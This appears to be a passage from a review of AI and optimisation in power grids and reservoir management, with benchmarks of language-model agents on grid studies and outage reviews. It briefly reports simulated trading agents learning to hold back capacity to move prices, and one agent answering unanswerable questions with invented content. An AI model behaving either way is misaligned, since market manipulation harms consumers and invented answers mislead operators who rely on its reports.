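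The test did not compare the agents with a central optimiser, so it is unclear how much better they could have done financially. It also left out the current limits of lines and transformers, so the overload in the street with 80 batteries would have counted as a violation only if it also pushed the voltage out of range. Zhou and colleagues reply that voltage is usually the tighter limit on local networks and that current limits would be easy to add. Voltage may be the tighter limit on long rural lines, but that is less likely on a crowded street with a small transformer.

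### Home batteries on real networks

A California programme in regular service has used home batteries to relieve particular local power lines. Sunrun (2026), which installs and runs home batteries, reports that the programme, run with the utility PG&E, covered more than 1,000 homes near more than two dozen constrained lines and substations. After three months of testing, the batteries responded more than 50 times between July and October 2025. The programme sent each location its own instructions, based on machine learning, weather forecasts and daily forecasts of local load. This layered form of central control avoids the main fault of a single price, which gives every street the same signal.

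An outside evaluator, Demand Side Analytics, found that the batteries sent power to the right place at the right time in nearly 99% of events. Loads stayed below the operating limit on every line and substation. These are good results from a real network, but Sunrun published them in a press release. Its summary also doesn't include an estimate of whether loads would have exceeded the limits without the batteries, so staying below them proves little. At 5 kW each, the batteries in the roughly 40 homes at each location could supply about 200 kW, which is small compared with a typical substation's load.

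Project EDGE, a trial in the Australian state of Victoria, tested a more general way of protecting local networks. The network company calculated how much power each home could safely import or export in each five-minute interval and sent these limits to the aggregators. Three aggregators then offered their customers' combined power in a simulated market and followed AEMO's dispatch instructions. The trial ran for 333 days with real homes and actual market prices.

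Such limits let the aggregator decide freely within a range the network can handle. It doesn't need to have a map of the wires or tell the network company what the owners plan to do. The protection depends on accurate forecasts and on every home keeping to its limit. AEMO (2023) notes that an aggregator's total doesn't show whether individual homes comply. For example, if two homes may export 3 kW each, and one exports 5 kW while the other exports 1 kW, their total is within the combined limit of 6 kW even though the first home has exceeded its own.

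Somebody also has to decide how to share out the capacity, because an optimiser can't settle what is fair. Setting limits to maximise total exports may give some homes much less than their neighbours, while equal shares can leave part of the network unused. Project EDGE compared both rules.

### A game in which more and more players use AI

Aggregators and power companies also compete with each other, and some will have better software than others. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, simulates what happens as AI spreads among these competitors.

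The players are generators, which pay to produce power, and aggregators, which benefit from supplying it to customers. All of them suffer a heavy penalty when supply and demand don't match. The measure of welfare is, in essence,

W = Σ Uᵢ(Pᵢ) over the aggregators − Σ Cᵢ(Pᵢ) over the generators − λ · |mismatch|

where Pᵢ is the power that player i consumes or produces, Uᵢ is an aggregator's benefit, Cᵢ is a generator's cost and λ is the weight of the penalty. When one player changes its power, its own payoff changes by the same amount as W. A player who does better for itself therefore always raises the welfare of the whole.

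In each round, one randomly chosen player picks a new action while the others keep theirs. The probability of choosing an action is proportional to exp(T · u), where u is the action's payoff and T sets how strongly players favour higher payoffs. Players with AI consider every possible action, while those without it consider only actions close to their current one. The researchers ran 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds at each level of adoption, from one to twelve AI users of each type.

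Welfare climbed slowly to near its maximum, around zero on the game's scale, when there were few AI users. With more AI users it climbed faster, but more runs later fell toward a stable low of about −4.5 million. When every player could consider every action, no run that settled at that low recovered. It is hard to say how many AI users were too many, because the paper describes its most stable case as having three of each type in one passage and six in another.

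Tapia and colleagues conclude that performance can fall when AI users' actions are unconstrained, AI users make up a large share of the players, and clearly inefficient moves remain possible. Such moves remain possible because players choose with some randomness. If a player has two options and the advantage of the better one multiplied by T is 5, the player picks the worse one about 0.7% of the time, and is almost certain to pick it at least once in 1,000 rounds. Without AI, the mistake is a small step that the next player can correct, but with AI it may change output enormously, and the next player may be unable to compensate or may make another mistake.

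The paper also tested three other advantages of AI: faster decisions, more reliable communication and a stronger preference for the best option. None of them lowered welfare. When AI users could consider only nearby actions, like everyone else, welfare settled at about −970,000. This was far better than the low level but much worse than the roughly −15,000 reached with a few unrestricted AI users, so tight limits also have a drawback.

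The result depends heavily on giving the players these advantages one at a time. No simulation gave AI users both a wide choice and better judgement, although a company would presumably buy the software for both. If the advantage multiplied by T were 10 instead of 5, the chance of any bad move in 1,000 rounds would be only about 4%. However, the game draws each player's mistakes independently, and companies that buy the same software may all make the same mistake at once, like the 10,000 batteries.

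The game also has no lines that can overload, no cascading failures and no grid operator who steps in. Tapia and colleagues acknowledge that a central authority might recover the lost welfare. They could not fully reproduce the published game they built on, and their paper has not been formally peer reviewed. The paper gives a reason to test how large a single automated decision should be, and Project EDGE's limits for each home are one practical way to cap that size. It can't support a prediction that real grids will run worse once some share of companies use AI.

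Rival companies can also do harm without making mistakes. The game rules this out by tying every player's payoff to the common welfare. In *Multi-Agent Deep Hedging*, Eschenbaum, Greber and Szehr (2025) trained self-interested agents to trade electricity between simulated households. The agents learned by themselves to hold back capacity, a familiar way for sellers to move the price in their favour. A cap on each action's size wouldn't prevent this, because a battery owner who offers less than the battery could supply is well within any export limit.

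## Operating reservoirs for water supply, flood protection and power

A large reservoir can hold winter rain until the following autumn, so its operators' decisions in December affect how much water a town will have in August. They make those decisions without knowing how much more rain will fall. Power dispatch software can minimise one total cost, but reservoir operators have no agreed goal, because cities, farmers, power companies, fisheries and people living on floodplains want different things from the same river.

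### Rule curves

Keeping a reservoir empty for flood protection conflicts with keeping it full for water supply. Hydropower also benefits from a high lake, because each cubic metre of water falls further and yields more energy. The usual compromise is a rule curve, or guide curve, which sets the highest level to which operators may normally fill the reservoir on each date. When a storm pushes the lake above the curve, they release the excess as soon as the river downstream can carry it.

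*Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment* (Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues, 2020) describes the curve for a lake in northern California that holds 116,500 acre-feet (an acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres). The curve allows 111,000 acre-feet in summer but only 68,400 in winter, which leaves 48,100 empty for floods. The US Army Corps of Engineers owns the dam and decides releases while the lake is above the curve, and the local water agency, Sonoma Water, decides them while it is below.

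The curve dates from the 1950s and depends on the calendar rather than the weather forecast. In December 2012 storms filled the lake above its winter limit, and the Corps released the excess as the rules required. Little rain followed, and the lake shrank over the next two years. Its water supply was already less reliable than its designers had assumed, because transfers from the neighbouring Eel River had fallen by 56% since 2006.

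### Working backwards from the future

The best release today depends on what the stored water will be worth later. Stochastic dynamic programming finds this value by starting at the end of the planning period and working backwards. Giuliani, Castelletti and colleagues (2016), in *Curses, tradeoffs, and scalable management*, write the recursion as

Qₜ(xₜ, uₜ) = E[ gₜ(xₜ, uₜ, εₜ₊₁) + γ · min Qₜ₊₁(xₜ₊₁, uₜ₊₁) ]

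Here xₜ is the storage at time t, uₜ is the release, εₜ₊₁ is the uncertain inflow and gₜ is the immediate cost. The minimum is over the next release, uₜ₊₁, so the second term is the lowest expected cost from then on. E averages over the possible inflows, and γ is again the discount factor. Once the program has Q for every storage level and date, the operator looks up the current level and picks the release with the lowest Q.

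A hypothetical lake can hold 3 units of water and now contains 2. The coming winter will bring either 0 or 2 units of inflow. Each unit that overflows causes flood damage of 10, and starting the summer with the lake s units below full causes a loss of s².

| Release now | Cost if winter is dry | Cost if winter is wet | Average, equal odds | Average, 90% chance of dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
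| 1 | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 5.0 | 8.2 |

If wet and dry winters are equally likely, the operator should release 1 unit of water. If a reliable forecast predicts a dry winter, it is better to keep all the water. The best release also depends on the penalty assigned to flooding. At equal odds, keeping all the water becomes the best choice if the penalty is less than 3 per unit of overflow, so whoever sets the penalty largely determines how much water the dam releases.

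### Too many lakes for a table

The amount of computing is proportional to

Nₓ^nₓ · Nᵤ^nᵤ · N_ε^n_ε

where nₓ, nᵤ and n_ε are the numbers of storages, releases and uncertain inflows, and each N is the number of levels used for one of them. With 20 storage levels each, four reservoirs have 20⁴ = 160,000 possible states and eight have about 26 billion. The program must also try every combination of releases in every state. With 20 possible releases per dam, even the four-reservoir network has about 26 billion pairs of state and release, before counting any inflows. Coarser levels help at a price. Five levels each would cut the eight-reservoir network to 390,625 states, but a single step would then be about a quarter of a lake.

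Giuliani and colleagues put the practical limit at two or three reservoirs. Using extra information, such as a snow measurement or yesterday's rainfall, makes the problem larger, because the program needs a model of how that quantity changes, which adds another state. The method also handles one goal at a time, so to explore a conflict between two goals, engineers have to combine them with weights and repeat the whole calculation for each set of weights. As with TenneT's switching plans, weighted sums can miss good compromises.

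### Searching for a rule instead

Direct policy search drops the table. Engineers choose a flexible formula for the release and let a computer search for its parameters. Giuliani and colleagues had the best results with

u = Σ wᵢ · φᵢ(I), where φᵢ(I) = exp[ −Σ (Iⱼ − cⱼ,ᵢ)² / bⱼ,ᵢ² ]

The inputs I are measurements such as storage and inflow. Each function φᵢ, like the kernel in Yokogawa's software, measures similarity. It compares the inputs with a centre cᵢ, and bᵢ sets how quickly the similarity falls as the inputs move away from that centre. The weight wᵢ determines how much water the dam releases when the inputs are near the centre. Six functions with five inputs and one dam need 66 numbers. Twenty functions with ten inputs and eight dams would need 560, which is far more manageable than 26 billion states.

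An evolutionary algorithm, like the one Groeneveld and colleagues tested on switching plans, then searches for good values. It simulates years of operation with each candidate rule and scores it on each goal separately. It produces a set of rules with different trade-offs, and people choose among them.

The test case was Hoa Binh, a reservoir on Vietnam's Da River that feeds a 1,920 MW power plant and protects Hanoi, downstream, from floods. The rules' inputs were the time of year (encoded as two numbers), the storage, the previous day's inflow and the flow in two other rivers that reach Hanoi. One search took about 50 minutes on a 32-processor machine. Dynamic programming took about 45 minutes per solution and would have needed about 40 solutions, or 30 hours, to explore the trade-offs as thoroughly. Even with carefully tuned weights, it gave only four usable trade-offs.

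Giuliani and colleagues designed the rules with river data from 1962–1969 and tested them on data from 1995–2004, where they clearly outperformed the dynamic programming solutions. Dynamic programming guarantees the optimum only for its own model, which here had coarse steps and a simplified description of how the rivers rise and fall together. The team accept that a better inflow model would have narrowed the gap, though it would have required more computing. Policy search has no such guarantee, and its results depend on the type of formula used for the rules. Rules built from neural networks did well on the design years but noticeably worse on the later ones.

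One compromise rule made physical sense. It released the most water in May and June, to make room for the monsoon, and held water back when the other two rivers ran high. These results came from simulations of one dam with two goals. At the Conowingo dam on the Susquehanna River in the United States, a city's water supply, cooling for a nuclear plant, hydropower and river flows required by federal rules compete. *Diagnostic Assessment of the Difficulty Using Direct Policy Search* found that balancing six goals there was very challenging even for modern search algorithms.

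### Four dams on the Nile

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025) compared policy search with reinforcement learning on a larger simulated system of four dams in Ethiopia, Sudan and Egypt, which release water once a month for 20 years. The four goals are to limit irrigation shortfalls in Egypt, limit them in Sudan, keep the water level behind Egypt's High Aswan Dam high enough, and generate hydropower at Ethiopia's Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam.

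The main measure was hypervolume, which grows as a set of policies gets closer to the best possible results and covers more of the trade-offs between goals.

| Method | Hypervolume relative to policy search | Policies in the final set |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary policy search | 100% | 327 |
| GPI-LS (reinforcement learning) | 68% | 41 |
| PCN (reinforcement learning) | 10% | 51 |
| CAPQL (reinforcement learning) | 1% | 9 |

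The comparison favours policy search in the amount of simulation used. The learning methods trained for 200,000 monthly steps, while policy search evaluated 20,000 rules. If each evaluation covered one full run of 240 months, policy search used 4.8 million steps, 24 times as many. Osika and colleagues chose these amounts because the results had stopped improving, so more training might not have helped much. However, the learning methods may have stopped at poor solutions that a different set-up would have avoided. In *Neuro-Evolutionary Direct Policy Search for Multiobjective Optimal Control*, Zaniolo, Giuliani and Castelletti (2022) count direct policy search as a kind of reinforcement learning, so the labels also overlap.

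### Forecasts at Lake Mendocino

Most heavy rain in the Lake Mendocino region comes from atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air that cross the Pacific and are visible days before they reach land. When no storm is coming, the dam's operators can safely keep water that the rule curve would require them to release, and they can lower the lake before a storm arrives.

The forecast must give operators enough time to release the extra water. According to *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, a set of Army Corps slides (Talbot and Yeates, 2026), the release takes two days, and the water needs another one to three days to flow past Guerneville, a town that often floods. The forecast therefore has to be good three to five days ahead. Releasing all 11,650 acre-feet of extra storage in two days means a flow of about 2,900 cubic feet a second, more than a third of the 8,000 that the Corps tries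 not to exceed at Hopland, upstream of Guerneville.

In the trials, a program used an ensemble, a set of possible river flows for the next 15 days, to calculate how the lake would respond to each flow. It recommended a release when the risk of overfilling was too high. For example, if 8 of 40 possible flows would overfill the lake and the accepted risk was 10%, the program would look for a release that reduced the 8 to 4. Corps staff saw the recommendation but did not have to follow it.

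The first trial, in the wet winter of 2018–19, had a mixed result. By mid-March the lake held nearly 10,000 acre-feet more than the old rules would have left in it. Operators then increased releases, and the whole gain was gone by about 6 April. Jasperse and colleagues think smaller releases could have saved much of it. In February, forecasters had failed to predict that an atmospheric river would stall over the basin, which gave operators less warning than usual. They still managed the lake safely, but the Corps was then reluctant to let the lake start refilling earlier in spring, although simulations had shown that this would save the most water.

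The second winter was the third driest in 127 years, and the lake ended it with over 11,000 acre-feet more than it would have held under the old rules, a gain of 19%. About 5,000 acre-feet of water came from the Eel River in February, when no rain fell, and would have flowed to the sea under the old rules. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025) claims that storage increased in both years, but in the first year this was true only during the winter. A wet spring fills the lake anyway, so the method helps most when rain comes early and then stops.

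### The new manual

The Corps approved a revised operating manual on 8 October 2025, its first to formally allow this use of forecasts. The rule curve is still the legal boundary between flood space and water supply, but the Corps's water manager may now choose whether to keep or release up to 11,650 acre-feet above it. In the winter of 2024–25, under a temporary permit, operators lowered the lake five times because of forecasts.

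The manual uses a simpler forecast than the trials did. The Corps's draft environmental assessment specifies the National Weather Service's single five-day forecast of river flows, according to *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations (FIRO)*, a page from RRFC, the local flood control district. A single forecast doesn't show how uncertain it is, but Sonoma Water still runs the ensemble program every day to give operators that information.

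Estimates of the water saved may not all cover the same reservoirs. Scripps Institution of Oceanography reports nearly 30,000 acre-feet saved at Lake Mendocino over three years. In CBS News' *Lake Mendocino reservoir at capacity; will use new water release guidelines*, a Sonoma Water engineer expects about 29,000 acre-feet in 2026 alone. That is more than twice the extra space in the lake, so the figure probably includes Lake Sonoma, a larger reservoir nearby where the Corps has used forecasts since 2023. Talbot and Yeates put the 2026 savings for the two lakes together at enough water for 58,000 homes, which matches 29,000 acre-feet if one acre-foot supplies two homes.

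Better use of forecasts can't make up for a lack of rain. In 2021, with the trials already under way, storage in Lake Mendocino fell to about 12,500 acre-feet. In November 2026 the lake's level was more than 7 feet lower than a year before, and the Corps closed both boat ramps, according to The Mendocino Voice's *Army Corps closes both Lake Mendocino boat ramps as water drops* (2026).

A 2024 law requires the Corps to include forecasts, as far as practicable, whenever it updates a manual. Using forecasts won't work equally well everywhere. Talbot and Yeates show that rainfall forecasts are most accurate in the western states and less accurate in the centre and southeast, where thunderstorms and tropical weather bring much of the heavy rain.

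### Learned controllers in 2025 and 2026

At Lake Mendocino, researchers use machine learning in a supporting role, to correct errors in weather forecasts. In recent research on learned controllers, the software chooses the water releases, but much of this work uses simulated reservoirs that are simpler than real ones.

*Gym4ReaL* (2025) includes a simulated dam with a daily release. The reward sums terms for meeting demand, avoiding overflow and not running short over time. A policy trained by reinforcement learning earned more reward than rules written by experts. This is encouraging but partly expected, because the policy was trained on that reward. In *Model-Driven Policy Optimization in Differentiable Simulators via Stochastic Exploration* (2026), the controller of a simulated reservoir network only has to keep each water level within a range, so the reward doesn't distinguish a farmer's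 water from a city's.

Other studies train AI to maximize profit. *DRL-Based Medium-Term Planning of Renewable-Integrated Self-Scheduling Cascaded Hydropower* (2025) trains a policy to set storage targets for a chain of hydropower plants, judging it by what the plants then earn in the electricity market. *State Representation Matters in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an agent to pump water uphill when power is cheap and release it when power is expensive. Its reservoir has no natural inflow and stores about 8 megawatt-hours, which Hoa Binh's turbines could produce in 15 seconds at full power. Profit is a reasonable goal for a closed reservoir like this one because it affects nobody downstream.

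*MARLIN* (2025) combines several learning agents with guidance from a language model and lists safety, supply, ecology and efficiency as separate goals. Its formula also gives each reservoir a weight that sets how much flood risk to populated areas counts, so a town's protection depends partly on a weight its residents may never see.

### Who sets the weights

Jasperse and colleagues compared the old rules with four ways of using forecasts at Lake Mendocino. They ranked the five options from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on each of 16 measures, then averaged the ranks within groups of measures. The table shows three groups and leaves out a fourth, flood risk at Lake Sonoma, on which the options did not differ. The last column is a simple average of these three groups.

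| Option | Extra water on 10 May (median) | Flood risk | Supply and environment | Recreation, power and operations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 0% | 3.7 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Ensemble forecasts, no rule curve | 27% | 2.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Rule curve with ensemble forecasts (used in the trials) | 15% | 1.2 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| The same, with earlier spring refill | 20% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
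| Five-day forecast | 18% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 2.9 |

With equal weights, the option with earlier refill scores highest, and the project's steering committee also preferred it. If supply and environment together count for 70% and the other two groups for 15% each, the best option is to abandon the rule curve. If recreation, power and operations together count for 70%, the version used in the trials scores highest. All three results come from the same simulations. A reinforcement-learning program that received only the weighted total would find one of these options without showing that different weights favor the others.

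The committee could consider more than a single number when choosing, including whether the Corps's standard software could run each option and how each option treated uncertainty. Its membership also mattered. It included water agencies, the Corps, weather and climate scientists, and the federal fisheries service. The city of Ukiah, which has a power plant at the dam, had no member, and the assessment found a benefit for every use it examined except hydropower. A committee that included Ukiah might have reached the same decision, but the city could have argued against it.

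Other bodies also have a say in how a reservoir is run. RRFC's *Current Russian River and Lake Mendocino Operations* explains that in May 2026 California's water board approved Sonoma Water's request to judge how dry the year was by storage in Lake Mendocino, not by inflow to a lake on the Eel River. An optimiser would not have had the authority to make that change. *Integration of FIRO and WCMs*, a set of slides by Malasavage, a Corps official who worked on the project, describes updates to water control manuals as "expensive, tedious, contentious, linear". They are tedious partly because the affected parties can object.

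A weighted sum has advantages. Every release favours some users over others, so an operator who states no weights still applies them implicitly, and perhaps inconsistently. Publishing the weights would at least let people challenge them. Few negotiators could compare all 327 Nile policies, so somebody has to shorten the list, and that person could also favour one side.

Even a full set of trade-offs depends on the choice of what to measure. At Hoa Binh, the flood measure is the square of the water's height above a threshold in Hanoi, averaged over all days. One day at a metre above the threshold therefore counts the same as four days at half a metre, although Giuliani and colleagues note that long floods can break dykes. On the Nile, the Ethiopian dam may protect Sudan from floods, but flooding is not among the four goals, so none of the 327 policies shows what Ethiopia or Egypt would give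 up for that protection.

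## Language-model agents in grid studies and control rooms

The controllers described so far work with measurements and forecasts. They can't read text such as an operating manual or a repair crew's request to take a line out of service, so people handle it. A large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, can read such a request and write a reply. A language-model agent also calls tools such as grid simulators and acts on the results over several steps.

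Researchers published several tests of language-model agents on grid work in 2026, and California's grid operator now uses some to review outage requests. In every case below, the agents advise people, and none operates equipment on a real grid.

### What a language model could add

An optimiser solves a problem that an engineer has already written down, but much of the work in a control room comes before the problem is written down. Suppose a crew asks to disconnect a transformer on Tuesday and adds in a comment that the job may run into Wednesday. Software that checks only the date field would miss the comment, but an agent could read it, look up overlapping outages, simulate each day and warn the operator that the outage would cause a problem on Wednesday.

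Agents could also explain options. Koster found that TenneT's operators can't discuss or refine the plans that GridOptions recommends. With a language model as the interface to such a tool, an operator could ask what happens if one substation has to stay as it is, and the model could rerun the search with that restriction.

Language-model agents already seem able to answer questions about grid rules. *Grid Agents* (Huang, Kapoor and Louise, 2026), a technical report by the company of the same name, describes a test of the company's own agent and Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on 45 questions about British grid regulation. Both could search 27 documents totalling 6,347 pages, and both answered every question correctly. The company's agent cited 97% of the right evidence and Claude Code 86%. Recognising that the documents contain no answer is harder, and it matters because an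 invented procedure leaves an operator worse off than no procedure. In a similar test on annual reports, the company's agent answered six of 51 unanswerable questions instead of declining them.

The most ambitious hope for these agents is that one could handle a situation nobody programmed it for by combining its tools in a new way. None of the tests below measures this ability. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* warns that AI could make erratic decisions in a natural disaster or another emergency poorly represented in its training data. A language model's training text covers more kinds of emergency than a policy trained in one simulator has encountered, but that is weak evidence that the model would choose the right switch in an ice storm.

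### One study from start to finish

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can carry out a grid study from the first look at the data to the final report. Suppose a town draws 300 MW over three identical lines, each able to carry 250 MW in an emergency. The agent would have to find out whether the town keeps its supply if any two lines fail, a stricter test than N-1 security.

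1. The agent inspects the case and finds that each line carries 100 MW.
2. It screens the possible failures with a quick estimate. When line k fails, the flow on line l becomes fₗ + Dₗ,ₖ · fₖ, where fₗ and fₖ are the flows before the failure and Dₗ,ₖ is the share of line k's power that moves to line l. Here that share is one half, so each failure adds 50 MW. Adding up two failures gives 200 MW on the last line, which looks safe.
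3. It checks the case with a full power-flow calculation. The last line in fact has to carry all 300 MW and is 50 MW over its limit. The estimate assumed that half of each failed line's power would move to the other failed line.
4. It proposes that a plant in the town produce 50 MW, and repeats the calculation. The last line now carries 250 MW, exactly its limit.
5. It writes a report with a log of every calculation, so that an engineer can check the work.

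An agent that stopped after the second step would have declared a dangerous case safe. To catch such errors, Mylonas and colleagues use a hidden evaluator, a program that recalculates everything after the agent submits its report. It gives full credit only for failures that the agent both reported and checked by calculation, and no credit for guesses.

### Finding the worst double failures

The test grid has 39 connection points and 46 lines and transformers, which makes 1,035 possible double failures. An agent may calculate up to 80 of them in full and then has to report the 20 it considers worst. A computer could calculate all 1,035 in moments, but the limit imitates the difficulty of checking larger grids, where 5,000 lines would make about 12.5 million pairs.

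The agents had two tools for ranking the pairs before checking them. One put pairs of heavily loaded lines first, and the other used estimates like the one in step 2. The table gives averages over eight versions of the grid with slightly different demand and generation.

| Method | Share of the 20 worst pairs found and reported | Severity of the worst pair found, relative to the true worst |
|---|---|---|
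| Script: check the most heavily loaded pairs | 52% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% | 96% |
| Script: check the pairs with the worst estimates | 8% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% | 90% |
| Script: check random pairs | 8% | 93% |
| Command-R 35B | 2% | 96% |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 1% | 83% |

GPT-5.5 found six of the worst 20 pairs, but it would have found about ten if it had checked the first 80 on the simple loading list, which was among its tools. Qwen3.5 worked through the other list, which was no better than chance. Either model could have run ten calculations on each list first to see which one gave worse failures. Command-R found some severe cases but submitted a report in only one of eight runs, and Mistral-Nemo stopped after 28 calculations on average.

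No language model used the redispatch tool, so the test did not measure how well the models choose remedies. A script that used it reduced the severity of the worst cases by only about 8%. The test also used the DC approximation of the grid, which does not model voltage, so an agent could get a perfect score and still miss a voltage problem like Spain's.

### Near-perfect scores on small problems

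Agents did much better on *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026), which set 41 kinds of engineering task, such as calculating the current in a short circuit, setting a protective relay, scheduling a battery or restoring supply after a fault. A program recalculates each answer and gives it zero if it breaks a physical or operating limit, however well the agent explains it. In June 2026, the coding agents Codex (with GPT-5.5) and Cursor (with Composer 2.5) both scored 0.97 out of 1 on the published tasks. They did slightly better on new versions generated from a private seed, so they had probably not just memorised the answers.

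Cheaper models did worse, and their scores depended heavily on the agent software used to run them. Four such models scored between 0.66 and 0.93 with a program called OpenCode, but between 0.44 and 0.85 with Aider, which was designed for editing code. They made errors that would worry an engineer. One reported a fault current a thousand times too small, and others produced schedules that overcharged or over-discharged a battery, or gave the wrong answer on whether a plant would stay connected through a voltage dip.

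The agents also exposed a mistake in the benchmark. All three agents in the main test located a fault in the same section of a line, and the evaluating program marked them wrong. Trashchenkov found that the program had misplaced one end of the faulty section. Its built-in checks had missed the error because the reference answers came from the same code. A program used to approve an agent's work can therefore also be wrong.

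These tasks are small, with a few connection points and short time series, and each set had only one case of each kind. They show that a good agent knows the methods. GPT-5.5 may have done so much better here than on the double-failure search because each task specifies exactly what to calculate, while in the search the agent has to decide where to look.

### Questions about electricity markets

Many energy analysts work mainly on prices and tariffs. To test agents on this kind of work, Akinpelu, Abbas and colleagues (2026) wrote 243 tasks about US electricity markets for *How Do Tool-Augmented LLM Agents Perform on Real-World Energy Analytics Tasks?*. In an easy task, the agent has to find the fees at each stage of a connection application. In a hard one, it has to calculate the most a four-hour battery in Texas can cost and still earn 13% a year from price differences alone. The agents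 could use nine kinds of tool, including market databases, tariff records and a battery optimiser.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy at 62%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 57% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 56%. The models usually chose a sensible approach but made mistakes in carrying it out, such as using data for the wrong market or period. They were also poor at citing sources unless the question named one. DeepSeek V3.2 failed to give a useful answer in 20% of tasks, often because the text it had to process exceeded its context window. On 30 of the hardest tasks, removing the specialised tools cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 48% to 25%.

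Three language models did the grading, including two of the models being tested. This probably didn't distort the ranking much, because those two came last on accuracy. A more serious limitation is that Akinpelu and colleagues set every model to low reasoning effort to save money, so the scores understate what the models could do.

### Newer models with proper solvers

Later in 2026, Huang and colleagues tested newer models on 519 tasks taken or adapted from eight benchmarks. Each task asks for one value, such as the voltage at a given point after a stated change. A correct answer earns full marks if there is evidence that the agent ran the right study on the right version of the grid, and half marks otherwise.

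| System | Tools | Score | Median time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid Studio (the company's agent) | Its own study tools | 99.9% | 13.9 s |
| Power-Agent | Claude Code with grid software and written instructions | 99.4% | 16.8 s |
| Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol | Python and a command line | 99.4% | 21.6 s |
| Claude Code | Python and a command line | 85.4% | 22.0 s |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | None | 40.8% | 58.2 s |
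| Claude Fable 5.1 | None | 28.3% | 162.5 s |

The first, second and fourth systems used the same language model, so the gap between 85% and 99% comes from the software and instructions around it. Without tools, even the best model got fewer than half the answers right. A language model can apparently do the arithmetic for a very small grid, but it needs a solver for anything larger.

The company's lead over the other tool users is less impressive than it looks in the table. When a benchmark needed a study that Grid Studio's tools didn't cover, the company extended the tools and reran the test. Grid Studio's times also exclude about 6.7 seconds for starting its solvers, while the coding agents' times include loading. With those seconds added, Grid Studio would be slower than Power-Agent. Its lead on large grids is more meaningful. Grid Studio passed 108 of the 109 tasks on grids with more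 than 2,000 connection points, while Codex passed 90.

These results don't replace the earlier ones. Huang and colleagues didn't rerun the market questions, and they turned PowerAgentBench-SS into 15 questions about single failures, so there is still no published result for newer models on the search for double failures. A newer model might well beat the simple script on that search, since doing so mostly requires trying both lists.

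### Studies for new connections

Anyone who wants to connect a solar farm or a data centre to the grid has to wait for a study of how the connection would affect the grid, and in many places the queue is years long. Language-model agents suit this work because no step has to be finished within seconds and an engineer can check the report before construction starts.

*Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an agent that reads a request in plain English and runs up to four stages of simulation. It first simulates normal operation and single failures. For solar, wind and batteries, it can also simulate the seconds after a fault and check whether the local grid is strong enough. To find the largest project a site can take, it repeatedly halves the range of possible sizes. Nine halvings narrow a 500 MW range to less than 1 MW. The agent then recommends approval or rejection, or calls the case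 borderline. With DeepSeek-V3, already an old model by then, it read all 50 test requests correctly but picked the right tool for only 84% of them.

Southern California Edison, a large electricity company, has tried a commercial system from ThinkLabs AI on part of its network. ThinkLabs AI (2026) says engineers spend about six hours on each request, but customers wait 30 to 35 days because the engineers have many other requests and duties. The software replaces the usual power-flow calculation with a neural network, and its agents recommend remedies such as a battery and write the report in under 90 seconds. The wait would shrink a lot only if engineers could also check these reports quickly, which requires knowing how often the reports are wrong.

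Agents are better at finding a remedy that works than at finding a cheap one. Huang and colleagues had their agent design grid reinforcements for five large projects, first alone and then with a conventional optimiser. Both sets of designs removed every overload the projects caused, but those made with the optimiser cost 33–67% less. In one case the cost fell from $481 million to $160 million. An engineer who checked only that the agent's design met the limits would have approved the $481 million plan.

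### Outage requests in California

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs the grid for about 80% of the state, according to Government Technology. It also oversees reliability across much of the western United States, where it receives more than 500 new requests for generator outages and 200 for transmission outages every day. Its analysts spend about 40 hours in total reviewing one day's outages. The outage figures come from *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro's account of a 2026 panel at which a CAISO representative presented the project. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which sells the software.

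The pilot began in July 2025, according to Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025). Operators tested four agents one at a time because "AI systems can hallucinate", or invent facts, as one person involved told Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. Khuhro says the agents are now in regular use. One writes a nightly report on the next day's outages and flags anything unusual. Another cites sources when it answers questions about operating procedures and past outages, and a third monitors critical outages and raises alerts. Human reviewers see the evidence and make the final decision.

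The nightly run covers more than 500 requests in under eight minutes, or less than a second each on average. It checks the modelling and market effects, compares each request with earlier ones and searches for keywords. At that speed, much of the work is probably routine checking, unless many agents work in parallel. Looking up a procedure now takes seconds instead of minutes.

Khuhro doesn't report how many of the 40 hours the agents save or how often they miss a conflict between two outages. The miss rate matters more. A reviewer who sees 20 of 500 requests flagged will naturally look less closely at the other 480, so human approval offers the least protection against errors the agents don't flag. CAISO could measure the miss rate by having analysts review a random sample of requests without seeing the agents' report.

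### Pacific Northwest National Laboratory

The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is working with Amazon on agents for emergencies such as wildfires, hurricanes and cyberattacks. AZoM reports that the partners will test them in PNNL's own operations centre, where researchers can try out scenarios without touching a working grid. Amazon's approach combines neural networks with explicit rules about physics to reduce invented answers. These agents would also advise, since the aim is decision support. The work is part of the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) explains that the programme also funds AI for connection studies.

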